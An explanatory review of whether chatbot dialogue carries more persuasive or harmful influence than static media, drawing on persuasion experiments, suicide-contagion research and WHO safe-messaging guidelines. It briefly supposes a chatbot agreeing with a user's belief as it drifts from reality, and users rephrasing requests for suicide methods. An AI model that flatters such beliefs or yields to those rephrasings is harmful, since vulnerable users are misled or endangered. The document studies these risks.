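# Interactive dialogue and static media: does interactivity change the risk of AI influence?

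## Static media, interactive dialogue and the argument that the difference matters

Static media are content fixed before anyone sees it, such as a newspaper article, a film, a leaflet or a single mass text message. Interactive dialogue is an exchange in which each reply depends on what the person has just said. Until recently that meant talking to another person, but now it also means talking to a chatbot, a program built on a large language model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics.

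Most of what researchers know about harm from media concerns static content, which cannot respond to its audience. The most serious example is suicide contagion, a rise in suicides that can follow media coverage of a suicide. Whether these findings apply to conversational AI depends on what interactivity adds. It might worsen the same harms, cause new kinds of harm, or have little effect of its own. This effect is hard to isolate because someone who talks with a chatbot for twenty minutes has usually also received more information than a leaflet holds, spent longer on the subject, and heard arguments tailored to them.

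### What interactivity means

The communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli complained in 1988 that interactivity was a widely used but underdefined term, and he proposed a definition that later researchers have built on. He defined it as the extent to which any third or later message in an exchange relates to the way earlier messages referred to still earlier ones, a wording reproduced in InterPARES's glossary entry on interactivity. The third message matters because a question and an answer alone don't show whether the parties are keeping track of the exchange.

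In *'Interactivity'* (1998), Jensen describes Rafaeli's three levels of communication. Communication is two-way when messages travel in both directions, whether or not they relate to each other. It is reactive when a message responds to an earlier one, and fully interactive when a message responds to a whole sequence of them. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he would give up his car if the bus were not so slow, then adds that he carries heavy tools to work. A reactive system responds only to the point about tools, while a fully interactive one considers both problems and suggests a shared van.

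Sundar, Bellur and colleagues, in *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, call this dependence on earlier messages contingency. They contrast it with a functional view, on which a medium is interactive if it offers features such as multimedia and tools for the user to operate. The distinction matters when reading older research because experimenters have sometimes called media "interactive" when they responded to users in only very limited ways. In one study that Sundar and colleagues describe, visitors saw identical material about a political candidate, either on one scrolling page or behind one or two layers of links. They found the layered versions more interactive, although the site never replied to them. Even adding live chat to a film-search site, in Sundar and colleagues' own experiment with 110 people, did not appreciably increase users' sense that the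 replies depended on what they had said.

For comparing risks, it makes sense to count an exchange as dialogue if it reaches at least the reactive level, and to judge this by the exchange itself rather than by how the user feels about it. Current chatbots normally reach the fully interactive level as well, because a language model takes the conversation so far as input each time it writes a reply.

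### Five companions of dialogue

Tailoring means fitting a message to the individual who receives it. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* distinguishes it from targeting, which aims at a subgroup whose members share some characteristic. A message can be tailored to a person's profile or to their stated reasons. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* (2024) gives the example of a health program that presents arguments for eating fruit only to users who have indicated that they eat none. This is tailoring to a profile, because the program has information about what the user does but not why. If the user had written that fruit costs too much and received a list of cheap fruit, that would be tailoring to stated reasons. Both forms are possible without a conversation, using only a questionnaire and a printer.

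Rebuttal means answering a person's objection with a counterargument. The writer of a leaflet can answer the objections most readers are likely to raise, but only someone who hears a particular reader's objection can answer it and then respond to the reader's reply.

A persuader in conversation may also tell people more. One measure of this is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. Claim density can vary while the exchange stays fully interactive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the message length and writing speed of expert human debaters, it still conversed but lost its persuasive advantage over them. A long printed report, by contrast, provides plenty of information without any interaction.

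Dialogue and static messages can also differ in how much time people spend on them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations that lasted nine minutes on average with a 200-word persuasive message, which most adults can read in about a minute. Apart from any other differences between the conditions, the conversation group spent far longer thinking about the subject.

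The last feature that often accompanies dialogue is a continuing relationship, which can also exist without it. Jensen recounts that in 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how close-ups, simulated eye contact and small talk created an apparent intimacy between television presenters and their viewers. They called this para-social interaction and stressed that it was one-sided, controlled by the presenter and unable to develop through mutual exchange. Dialogue can also take place without a continuing relationship, as in a three-minute chat with a help desk.

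Experimenters can hold constant some of the factors that accompany interactivity while they vary the format, though rarely all of them. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same five arguments and five facts about recycling or public transport into an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game, and gave each of 43 participants one version. The software tracked which facts it had presented, so that people in the chat and the game saw all five before they could finish. This design equalises the core information but not the time spent, since the interactive sessions could run to 25 minutes.

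### Hard cases

Some media are hard to classify as static or interactive. A personal letter is static because the writer cannot change it after posting it, even if they know the reader well and are answering objections from the reader's last letter. A correspondence that goes on for months, however, is a slow dialogue.

Jensen, drawing on the media theorists Bordewijk and Kaam, distinguishes conversation, in which both sides produce the messages, from consultation, in which the user picks from a stock that somebody else has produced. A recommendation feed combines consultation with record-keeping. The platform logs what a user watches and selects the next item accordingly, but the videos themselves don't change. A branching video game is also consultation, because its writers finish every scene before anyone plays. The text game that Alavi and colleagues built is conversation, because players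 could type any move they liked and a language model wrote what happened next.

A scripted phone call is static if the caller reads the same lines whatever the answer, but reactive if the script includes stock replies to common objections. Some evidence suggests that the channel alone adds little. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, a literature review, summarises a 2010 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi. Across 88 studies of computer-tailored health messages, they found no significant differences between print, computer and automated phone. However, automated phone lines of that period were far less interactive than chatbots.

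The most instructive case is a single AI reply to the reasons a person has just given. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Some then had a full dialogue with an AI, and others received one reply. That reply was not static media as defined above, because it was not fixed in advance, although Costello and colleagues call it a static message. The exchange ended before Rafaeli's third message, so it offered tailoring and rebuttal without continuation. The single reply had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect.

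The table compares each case with a short article and adds an open-ended chatbot conversation for reference.

| Case | Dialogue? | Tailoring | Rebuttal | More information | More time | Continuing relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal letter | No | Yes | Of objections the writer knows | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |
| Recommendation feed | No | To a profile | No | Yes | Yes | One-sided |
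| Branching video game | No | To choices made | Only if pre-written | Often | Yes | One-sided |
| Scripted phone call | Reactive at most | Little | Stock answers | Little | A little | No |
| One AI message answering stated reasons | One reply only | To stated reasons | Once | Often | Little | No |
| Open chatbot conversation | Yes | To stated reasons | Repeated | Usually | Usually | Possible |

### How researchers measure an effect

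To learn whether a message changes minds, researchers usually run a randomised comparison, in which they assign people to groups by chance. The groups then start out alike in age, politics and every other trait, apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment. The control group receives no persuasion but ideally does something otherwise similar. In the second of the two experiments by Costello and colleagues, the treated group discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI, while the control group talked with an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system.

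Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after. The average fell from 80.5 to 65.9 in the treated group, a drop of 14.6 points. It also fell by 1.4 points in the control group, where nobody had argued with the participants. A small drop was to be expected because the experimenters had kept only people whose first rating was 50 or higher, and people selected for a high score tend to score slightly lower the next time (regression to the mean). Subtracting the control group's drop leaves an effect of about 13 percentage points.

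A percentage point here is one step on the 0–100 scale, so an effect of 13 points does not mean that 13% of people changed their minds. Among those who began above the midpoint, 23.1% of the treated group and 1.5% of the control group ended below it. Points also differ from relative percentages, which sound larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that, for one model, conversation moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, more than a static message did. These figures imply that the static message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10.

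A standardised effect size divides the difference between groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings vary around their average. This allows comparison between studies that used different scales. For the conspiracy dialogues it was 0.88, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. That spread was narrow partly because the study excluded everyone below 50. With a spread of 30 points, the same shift would have given an effect size of 0.44, so a large standardised effect can reflect a uniform sample as well as a strong message. The 95% confidence interval was 0.69 to 1.07, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. If the interval for a difference between two conditions includes zero, the experiment has failed to show a difference, but one may still exist.

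No researcher could ethically run a trial of this type with suicide deaths as the outcome. Studies of suicide coverage instead compare death rates before and after the coverage appears, so the effects of static media and chatbots are mostly measured in different units.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for treating dialogue as a separate risk can be made in five steps, ending with the conclusion. This section follows each step with the most serious doubt about it.

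1. The harm that static media cause depends on what they contain and how many people they reach. Yet one article can leave thousands of readers unmoved and affect someone who was already in crisis, so the state of the audience may matter as much as either.

2. Dialogue adds tailoring, rebuttal and continuation. But letters, feeds and well-made leaflets supply some of these too, and a given chatbot conversation may contain none of them.

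3. These additions raise the effect of each exposure. In two experiments with 3,681 participants, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage over a single generic message for either a message written to fit the recipient or a six-turn conversation.

4. The additions also create types of harm that a fixed text cannot cause, as when a chatbot agrees, turn after turn, with a belief that is drifting away from reality. A sceptic can reply that people have always found agreement in the books they choose and companionship in television presenters, and that these are old harms in a new medium.

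5. Evidence, rules and tests built for static media therefore understate the risk from AI. Against this, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure, so a weak message that millions see may outweigh a potent 14-minute chat that few people would sit through unpaid.

Two separate arguments support the conclusion that the difference matters, and they call for different remedies. If dialogue makes familiar harms larger, existing tests need to account for larger effects, and existing rules may need stricter limits. If dialogue creates new harms, those tests and rules target the wrong ones. Dialogue could create new harms even if tailoring and rebuttal made a single exposure no more persuasive.

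The argument omits two of the five companions, information and time. This is a weakness because Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage over human experts mainly to the volume of claims it can deliver. If they are right, any source that can supply many relevant claims quickly poses the risk, and a rule written for conversations would not cover a long tailored message. The word "understate" also refers only to missed harms. Costello and colleagues used tailoring and rebuttal to weaken false beliefs, so a test without those features can miss benefits too.

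## What media reports and stories about suicide do to suicide rates

Research on suicide contagion is the main evidence for the argument's first premise, which concerns the harm that static media cause. No suicide has a single cause. Psychiatric illness, stressful events and social circumstances all contribute, so researchers study whether a report or story can increase deaths among people already at risk.

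In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), the sociologist David Phillips reported that between 1947 and 1968, suicides in Britain and the United States increased immediately after newspapers publicised a suicide. The increase was larger for stories that received more publicity, and it occurred mainly where the story ran. Phillips called this the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, in which a young man dies by suicide. People at the time believed that readers were imitating him, and some countries banned the book.

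Researchers have since published more than 150 studies of the question, and reviewers who count the results disagree about how many found a harmful effect. *Suicide and the news and information media* (2018) covers 56 studies of newspapers, the vast majority of which suggest a link between reports and later suicidal behaviour. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) covers 98 original studies of traditional media, of which 69 reported a harmful effect, 16 no effect, 9 mixed results and 4 a protective effect. But the sociologist Steven Stack, in an earlier count of 55 studies, reported that only 36% found a Werther effect. Such counts give weak and strong studies equal weight and don't show how large an effect is.

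### News of celebrity deaths

In 2020, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled results from existing studies in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*. They looked for studies that compared suicides before and after news coverage and followed the population for no more than two months. They found 31, none of which had a low risk of bias, and used the 20 with a moderate risk for their main analyses.

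Fourteen of these studies were about coverage of celebrity suicides. Their pooled rate ratio, which is the number of suicides after the coverage divided by the number expected without it, was 1.13 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.18). A population that would otherwise have had 100 suicides in the follow-up period, typically four weeks, had about 113. For comparison, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a 6% rise in suicides at the time of the 2009 financial crisis, although that rise lasted longer.

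When reports described how the celebrity had died, deaths by the same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%) across 11 studies. For a method that accounts for 20 of every 100 suicides, that would mean 6 additional deaths, compared with 13 in the overall estimate. The increase in all suicides is evidence against the explanation that people only changed methods.

The team found no clear association between reporting on suicide in general and suicide rates. The rate ratio for each additional article was 1.002, with an interval (0.997 to 1.008) that included no change. This result is inconclusive because it comes from only five studies, mostly in one region of the world, which typically looked only at the following day. If the effect of each article multiplies, the interval for ten extra articles runs from a 3% fall to an 8% rise. The studies also combined all kinds of reports, so the effects of harmful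 and helpful articles may have cancelled out.

The celebrity estimate has weaknesses too. Results varied widely between studies, with a 17% rise after the deaths of entertainers and 8% after those of other public figures. Three of the 14 studies were about the same man, the American actor Robin Williams, and keeping only the best of the three lowered the overall rise to 10%. There were also signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and not null ones. Without such bias, the studies should scatter evenly around the average, but few fell between no effect and the average. This suggests that some weaker results were never published and that 13% is too high. However, several studies included regional politicians whom most people had never heard of, which would make the average understate the effect of a really famous death. An increase of roughly a tenth after the suicide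 of a well-known person is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it is an average over very different cases.

### How a series of monthly totals can reveal a cause

Randomised trials are ruled out, so most studies use an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a statistical model to suicide data from the months before an event, use it to forecast the months afterwards, and attribute the difference between the actual and forecast figures to the event.

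Felton (2023), in *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*, studied American girls aged 10 to 19 after 31 March 2017, when Netflix released a drama about a teenage girl's suicide. Emergency departments recorded about 9,450 visits for self-harm by girls of that age in March and 10,460 in April, an increase of roughly 1,000. Felton put the effect higher, at 1,297 visits, or 14%, which implies that his model had forecast a fall to about 9,160. If the model had forecast 10,000 visits, the same data would have given an effect of only 460, so the estimate can be no better than the forecast.

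A forecast can fail because a long-term trend speeds up, the model misjudges a seasonal pattern, or another event coincides with the coverage. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended Phillips's data to 1977 and again found that national suicides rose after stories about prominent suicides. It also raised the possibility that recessions explained the link, since both prominent suicides and suicides in general may be more common during them.

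The effect of grief is harder to separate from the effect of coverage. The death of a much-loved singer distresses people whether or not newspapers dwell on it, and the most loved celebrities also receive the most coverage. Phillips and *Suicide and the news and information media* both report that suicides rise more when coverage is heavier, but this pattern would appear even if grief caused the entire rise.

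Some findings help separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the death itself. Phillips found that suicides increased mainly where the story ran, although a local death would also cause more grief locally. Domaradzki describes studies in which suicides fell during newspaper strikes. He also recounts that suicides rose after a German television drama about a student's death, and rose again when the broadcaster repeated it, although the student was fictional. None of these findings would be convincing alone, but together they make it unlikely that grief explains the whole increase.

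Population totals do not show whether any of the people who died had seen a particular report or story. Interviews can fill part of this gap. After a 1996 episode of the British hospital drama *Casualty* showed an act of self-harm, hospital visits for the same type of self-harm rose by 17% in the following week, and according to Domaradzki, a fifth of patients said the programme had influenced their decision. People in distress may misjudge what influenced them, but such interviews at least connect the broadcast to individuals.

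### Fiction and the dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Fiction is useful to researchers because viewers have no real death to mourn, but the evidence is much thinner than for news. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found 12 usable studies, six on deaths and six on suicide attempts. Only two of the six on deaths had a moderate risk of bias, and these gave a pooled increase in suicides of 18% (9% to 27%) in the programme's target audience. Adding the four weaker studies left the estimate at 18% but widened the interval to 0% to 40%. The results of the two better studies of attempts differed so much that their pooled increase of 33% could have been due to chance.

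The two better studies on deaths, one in the United States and one in Canada, both examined the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, the drama that Felton studied. Two members of the meta-analysis team had led them. The 18% figure therefore describes the possible effect of one series, and its credibility depends on a long debate about that series.

Netflix's *13 Reasons Why* follows the aftermath of a 17-year-old girl's suicide. Suicide-prevention organisations immediately objected that it showed her death in graphic detail and made seeking help look futile. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) examined monthly deaths in the United States from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the suicide rate in April 2017 was 29% higher than trend and season would predict, and the team estimated 195 additional deaths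 by the end of the year. They found no increase in suicides among adults, or in homicides, which might also have risen if a wider social disturbance were responsible. But two findings do not fit the explanation that the series caused the rise. The team had expected girls to be more affected but found a clear increase only among boys, and the rate was already unusually high in March, although Netflix released the series on the last day of that month.

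In a separate study, *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues used records going back to 1999 and a slightly wider age group, 10 to 19. Netflix does not publish the viewing figures they needed, so they used posts on Twitter and Instagram to judge when interest in the show was high. Between April and June they found 94 more suicides than expected, an increase of 13%. The increase was 12% among boys and 22% among girls, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Both teams used the same national death records, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, and an unusual spring in 2017 would have affected both results.

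Netflix objected on similar grounds. In a statement quoted in AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), it pointed to increases among girls in November 2016 and March 2017, before the series was available.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, reanalyzed the monthly data. Suicides among boys had been rising at an accelerating rate, and he removed this trend before testing for an effect. He found the same increase in April as Bridge and colleagues, but the increase in March was just as large, and there was none in the three months after the release. Among girls, he found a small rise in April that could have been due to chance. He thought this was a more plausible sign of contagion than the result for boys, because there was no similar rise in March.

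In *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied that both of their models had included trend and season. They added that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout March, and that male viewers could identify with a boy in the series who also attempts suicide. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer thought it implausible that a trailer could have as much effect as the programme, and noted that Google searches about suicide had not noticeably increased before 6 April.

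Romer had argued that monthly totals might be too crude to show whether the series had an effect, and in December 2022 he published an analysis of weekly deaths from 2013 to 2018. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial '13 Reasons Why' findings*, he found that adolescent suicides rise every spring and fall in the summer, following the school year. After adjusting for this pattern, he found no effect of the series. The earlier teams had also adjusted for season, so the disagreement is about how to adjust. Bridge and colleagues used smooth curves, which may fit a school calendar poorly.

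The effect of *13 Reasons Why* on deaths is therefore unproven, and the same doubt applies to the 18% in the meta-analysis. Felton's result on self-harm is harder to dismiss because it fits the prediction that girls would be most affected. Emergency visits rose among teenage girls but not boys, and stayed high for two months. Since self-harm among teenage girls is usually non-fatal, the series could have affected many of them without detectably changing the number of deaths. Felton accepts that his estimate is probably somewhat biased, but after further checks he thinks the bias is small.

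### Stories of coping

The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after media stories about people who overcome a suicidal crisis. Researchers named it after Papageno, a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who overcomes such a crisis after three boys talk with him.

*Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) compared harmful and helpful stories among 6,367 articles from the Toronto media market between 2011 and 2014. The researchers classed 2,882 articles as potentially harmful because they reported a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide along with the method. Another 355 contained something potentially protective, such as a message of hope or an alternative to suicide, and mentioned no suicide or attempt. For each article, the researchers compared the number of suicides in the city in the week before publication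 with the numbers in the four weeks after it. Suicides rose or levelled off after the potentially harmful articles, declined after the potentially protective ones, and hardly changed after the remaining 3,130.

Both effects would predict this pattern, but the study supports it less firmly than 6,367 articles might suggest. The team treated each article as an independent event, but all the articles from a given week share the same death count, and four years contain only about 208 weeks. Editors may also be more likely to run stories of hope after a spate of suicides, when the number would probably fall back anyway. Because the team reused data from an earlier project, they had to infer each article's narrative from a checklist of its contents.

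The best-known example of a helpful effect is "1-800-273-8255", a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic. Its title was the telephone number of the national suicide prevention lifeline, which people in the United States can now also reach by dialling 988. According to Hawley and colleagues' summary of the research, calls to the lifeline increased greatly, and suicides fell during the periods when people were discussing the song most on social media. The increase in calls is persuasive evidence of the song's effect because few other events would prompt people to ring that number. The fall in deaths is open to the same objections as the rise after *13 Reasons Why*, including the doubt that a forecast can isolate the effect of a single series or song.

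Trials avoid this problem. A story of coping is unlikely to hurt anyone, so researchers can ethically assign it at random. In their 2021 meta-analysis, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that such stories may reduce suicidal thoughts. One was a randomised online trial of suicide-awareness materials among people who had recently had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt, and another was a laboratory experiment with films. These designs can show that the material caused the change, but they measure suicidal thoughts, and most people who have them do not go on to attempt suicide.

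Researchers have also studied protective reports less than harmful ones, according to *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012), a review of 56 articles. The four protective results in Domaradzki's review followed either newspaper strikes or the introduction of reporting guidelines, so they show the effect of having fewer harmful stories rather than the effect of publishing helpful ones.

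### Why a story might influence someone

One explanation for these effects is that audiences identify with the people in the stories. Domaradzki calls this identification horizontal when those people share the audience's age, sex or situation, and vertical when the audience admires them. A second is social learning, or picking up behaviour by watching others. Someone in a crisis may learn from one story that suicide is a response to problems like theirs, or from another that people get through such problems. Coverage may also make a method come to mind more readily for someone already considering suicide.

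The news data give some support to each explanation. Total suicides rise after celebrity deaths, which would be hard to explain if coverage only brought a method to mind. But deaths by the reported method rise more, which suggests that details matter as well. Entertainers' deaths have a stronger effect, and suicides do not increase after the death of someone the public regards as a villain. Both findings fit vertical identification.

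Similarity to the person who dies appears to matter even when the audience does not admire that person. Felton chose *13 Reasons Why* partly because its character is a bullied schoolgirl played by an actress few viewers had heard of. His results suggest that an audience can respond to someone like themselves who has no special status. Bridge and colleagues note that the increase in suicides after Robin Williams died was greatest among men. Their own finding of an increase among boys after the series does not fit this pattern, because the character is a girl, and this is one reason to doubt that the series caused the increase.

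The effects of prominence and repetition are hard to separate because the deaths of famous people also receive the most repeated coverage. Stack's reviews, which Domaradzki summarises, suggest that imitation is more likely when several media report the same suicide. Stack also found that studies of real suicides were about four times as likely to detect imitation as studies of fictional ones. This does not mean that news is four times as dangerous as fiction, because the figure measures how often researchers find an effect, and an effect can be easier to find when studies are large or the dates are clear.

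In all of these explanations, the response to the same content depends on who encounters it. According to a 2020 meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, studies of individuals have found harmful effects on mood and suicidal thoughts, especially among people who had contemplated suicide before.

### What audiences choose and pass on

Even when the content is fixed, people choose what to watch, when to stop and how to interpret it, which complicates any estimate of harm. Romer and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 18 to 29 before and after the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that viewers who stopped partway were especially likely to show an increase in suicide risk, while those who watched to the end showed a decrease and were more willing to help others in distress. The later episodes may have helped viewers, but it is at least as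 likely that those who were already struggling found the series too painful to finish.

Selection can also make a series look safer than it is. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues list a survey of 21,062 Facebook users who had liked the series. Of those who had suicidal thoughts beforehand, 59% said they had fewer after watching and 17% said they had more. People who disliked the series or found it upsetting would have been much less likely to take part. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023) reviewed 27 articles about the series and found benefits, such as a greater willingness to seek help, as well as harms among vulnerable viewers. The studies' methods were too limited to establish that the series caused either.

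Felton points out that the release of a series could also affect someone who never watched it, if a friend watched it and then self-harmed, or if posts about the show started conversations about self-harm. He therefore studies the effect of the release rather than the effect of watching.

*Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (2024) uses ideas from infectious disease models to study contagion. In these models, the spread of a disease or an idea depends on how many people can pass it on and how many are susceptible. An early increase can therefore lead to a later one, even if the original report is no longer in the news.

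Social media make this passing-on faster and more visible. Hawley and colleagues mention an earlier study in which exposure on social media appeared to follow the same pattern as newspaper stories, with harm after some narratives and protection after others. *Online propagation of emotions* (2025) examines how people reshare posts after celebrity suicides, and *Public and mental health professionals' perspectives on social media and suicide exposure* (2025) covers how the public and clinicians see the problem. Neither resharing nor opinion is a measure of deaths, so this kind of evidence cannot yet show whether suicide stories are more harmful on social media than in newspapers.

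The measured effect of static media already includes the effect of some dialogue, which matters when comparing static media with chatbots. A report of a suicide prompts people to talk to friends, post about it or ring a helpline, and each of those exchanges may raise or lower the risk. Monthly suicide totals combine the effects of these exchanges with the effect of the report itself.

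## Safe-messaging guidelines and which of their rules apply to a conversation

Safe-messaging guidelines use research on contagion to advise journalists and others who write about suicide. The international set is the World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), the fourth version of a resource first published in 2000. It has six recommendations on what to do and eight on what to avoid. It advises journalists to say where readers can find help, give accurate facts and tell stories of people who coped with a crisis. It advises against describing the method, naming the place, reporting the contents of a final note, blaming the death on one cause or presenting suicide as a solution to problems.

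Some of the advice is specific. Newspapers should put a report on an inside page, and headlines should not contain the word "suicide" unless the article is about prevention. The list of helplines should be short because a long one can overwhelm people. If a report mentions a method at all, it should do so once, in the middle and in general terms.

National guidelines broadly follow the international ones, according to *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, the American Association of Suicidology's *Media Reporting* page refers journalists to the WHO resource. Australia has its own guidelines, *Reporting Suicide and Mental Illness*, which journalists helped to write and the Mindframe project promotes through briefings, newsroom visits and follow-up support. Guidelines are usually voluntary,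 although some professional bodies have written them into their codes of practice.

### Whether the guidelines work

The best-known success comes from Vienna, where experts issued guidelines in 1987 on reporting subway suicides. The World Health Organization cites research in which sensational coverage declined, subway suicides fell by 75% and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. These figures come from one city without a comparison group. If the experts acted because deaths had been unusually frequent, some fall was likely anyway. A later study of the whole of Austria is more persuasive because suicides fell most in the regions where newspapers worked closely with the people behind the guidelines.

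Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries. Fourteen measured whether reporting improved after guidelines came out, and three measured suicides. Reporting clearly improved on three recommendations. Stories became 33% more likely to leave out the method (95% confidence interval 15% to 53%), so if 45 in every 100 stories left it out before, about 60 would afterwards. They also became 56% more likely to educate the public about suicide and 16% more likely to avoid a single-cause explanation.

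For the other ten recommendations in the analysis, the evidence of improvement was weak or absent. Stories were about three and a half times as likely to include information on where to find help, but the interval around that estimate ranged from a slight decrease to a thirteenfold increase. Placement and repetition, the use of photographs and the reporting of final notes did not improve.

The pooled suicide rate was 3% lower after the guidelines were released, with an interval from 16% lower to 11% higher. The results of the three studies behind this figure, one from Austria and two from Canada, differed far more than chance would explain. Scotti Requena and colleagues calculated the pooled figure from yearly rates before and after each release, so a decline already under way would make the guidelines look more effective. The Austrian data cover 17 years before the guidelines and 18 after,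 long enough for many other things to change. The second Canadian follow-up ran from 2019 to 2021, which overlapped with the pandemic.

All 15 studies compared outcomes before and after guidelines were introduced, and none used the standard scoring systems for suicide reporting. Several of the reviewers also wrote studies included in the review. They conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm, which is reasonable given what the rules contain, although the interval for suicides does not rule out harm. The evidence that guidelines change what journalists write is fairly good, at least for how they report suicide methods, but the evidence that guidelines save lives comes mostly from Austria. Anyone who applies the rules to chatbots is relying more on the contagion research that inspired them than on studies of the rules themselves.

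### The rules in a chatbot's reply

The table takes the WHO recommendations in order and considers what each would mean for a chatbot.

| WHO recommendation | In a chatbot's reply |
|---|---|
| Say where to find help | Applies, and the reply can suit the person's country and age |
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | Applies |
| Tell stories of coping | Applies, if the story suits the person's situation |
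| Take particular care over celebrity suicides | Applies when a user asks about one |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | Changes: the bereaved person may be the user |
| Recognise the effect on media professionals | Applies only to staff who review conversations |
| Avoid prominent placement and repetition | No placement; repetition depends on the user |
| Do not describe the method | Applies, but users can ask for it |
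| Do not name the place | Applies, but users can ask for it |
| Do not sensationalise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution | Applies, including when the user presents it that way |
| Do not give a single cause | Applies, including to the user's own explanation |
| Avoid sensational headlines | No headline |
| Avoid photographs, footage and links | Applies if the chatbot can show them |
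| Do not report the details of a final note | Applies, but does not cover a request for help writing one |

The rule about methods matters at least as much in a chat as in a newspaper, because someone who asks a chatbot about methods may well be in danger, while most people who read a news report are not. The rule is also harder to apply in a chat. A single general mention is a workable compromise in print because readers cannot ask for more, but a chatbot's users can. Some who ask have good reasons, such as a student writing about prevention or a parent worried about what is in the house. The same answer could help one person and endanger another, and the chatbot may have only one sentence to judge by.

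Safe-messaging guidelines advise against attributing suicide to a single cause, and the World Health Organization gives the end of a relationship as an example. In a conversation, the single-cause explanation often comes from the user, as when a man tells a chatbot that he wants to die because his wife has left him. A good reply would take the loss seriously without agreeing that it explains everything or leaves him no other choice. If the chatbot simply agreed, it would break both this rule and the rule against presenting suicide as a solution.

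Information on help is easier to get right in a conversation, at least at first, because a chatbot can ask where someone lives and whether they would rather call or text, while a newspaper prints the same number for every reader. The journalist's duty ends once the number is in the article. In a chat, the person may reply that they called last week and it didn't help, or that they are afraid the police will come, and the guidelines don't cover how to respond.

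Rules about headlines and page order have no equivalent in a private conversation. Neither does the advice against flooding a community with reports, because one person's chat adds nothing to public coverage. The WHO does consider that readers may respond, and advises news sites to switch off, or at least moderate, comments on reports of a particular suicide. A chatbot cannot switch off replies because it needs them to hold a conversation.

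### What publishers never had to decide

Journalists rarely learn that a particular reader is in danger, so their guidelines do not cover how to respond when someone discloses an intention to die. Crisis lines exist for this situation. Their staff generally ask callers directly about suicidal thoughts, find out how immediate the danger is and agree with the caller on what to do next. Many services will send emergency help if a life is at immediate risk, but do so without the caller's consent only as a last resort.

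The World Health Organization tells journalists that talking openly about suicide does not lead someone to take their life and can give them time to reconsider. It also advises taking any mention of suicidal feelings seriously and notes that people in a crisis are often undecided about dying. These facts support asking a user directly about suicide, even though safe-messaging guidelines tell writers to be sparing with the subject. Deciding when to ask is difficult for a chatbot because many people hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them, and many others mention death for ordinary reasons. It seems better to ask too often than too rarely, since a needless question causes some awkwardness, but a missed hint could leave someone in danger without help.

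Repeated requests are another problem that print does not have. A user who is refused information about a method can rephrase the question, claim to be writing a novel or ask for the answer in parts. A human listener would normally treat the second request as a sign of greater danger and ask about it. A chatbot that only repeats its refusal follows the rule on methods but ignores the possibility that the user is in greater danger. The section on agreement and feedback in long conversations covers whether safeguards hold up over many turns.

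Unlike an article, a conversation also has no fixed end. If a chatbot stops replying to someone in crisis, it may leave them alone at the worst moment, but if it carries on indefinitely, it may take the place of people who could do more. A crisis-line worker can stay on the line while a colleague arranges help, but a chatbot that only displays a number leaves the person to make the call, which may be hard for someone in severe distress.

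The WHO resource comes closest to a rule for these cases in an annex on digital media. The annex describes best practices that suicide-prevention organisations, including the national lifeline in the United States, drew up with companies such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Under these practices, online services should have policies on how and how quickly to respond to users who may be suicidal, and when to involve the police. The annex also mentions #chatsafe, Australian guidelines that help young people talk safely about suicide online. Both are at least meant for settings where somebody will reply. But the best practices were designed for platforms on which users mostly communicate with each other, and #chatsafe for young people themselves, so neither specifies what a machine should write when it is the only other party.

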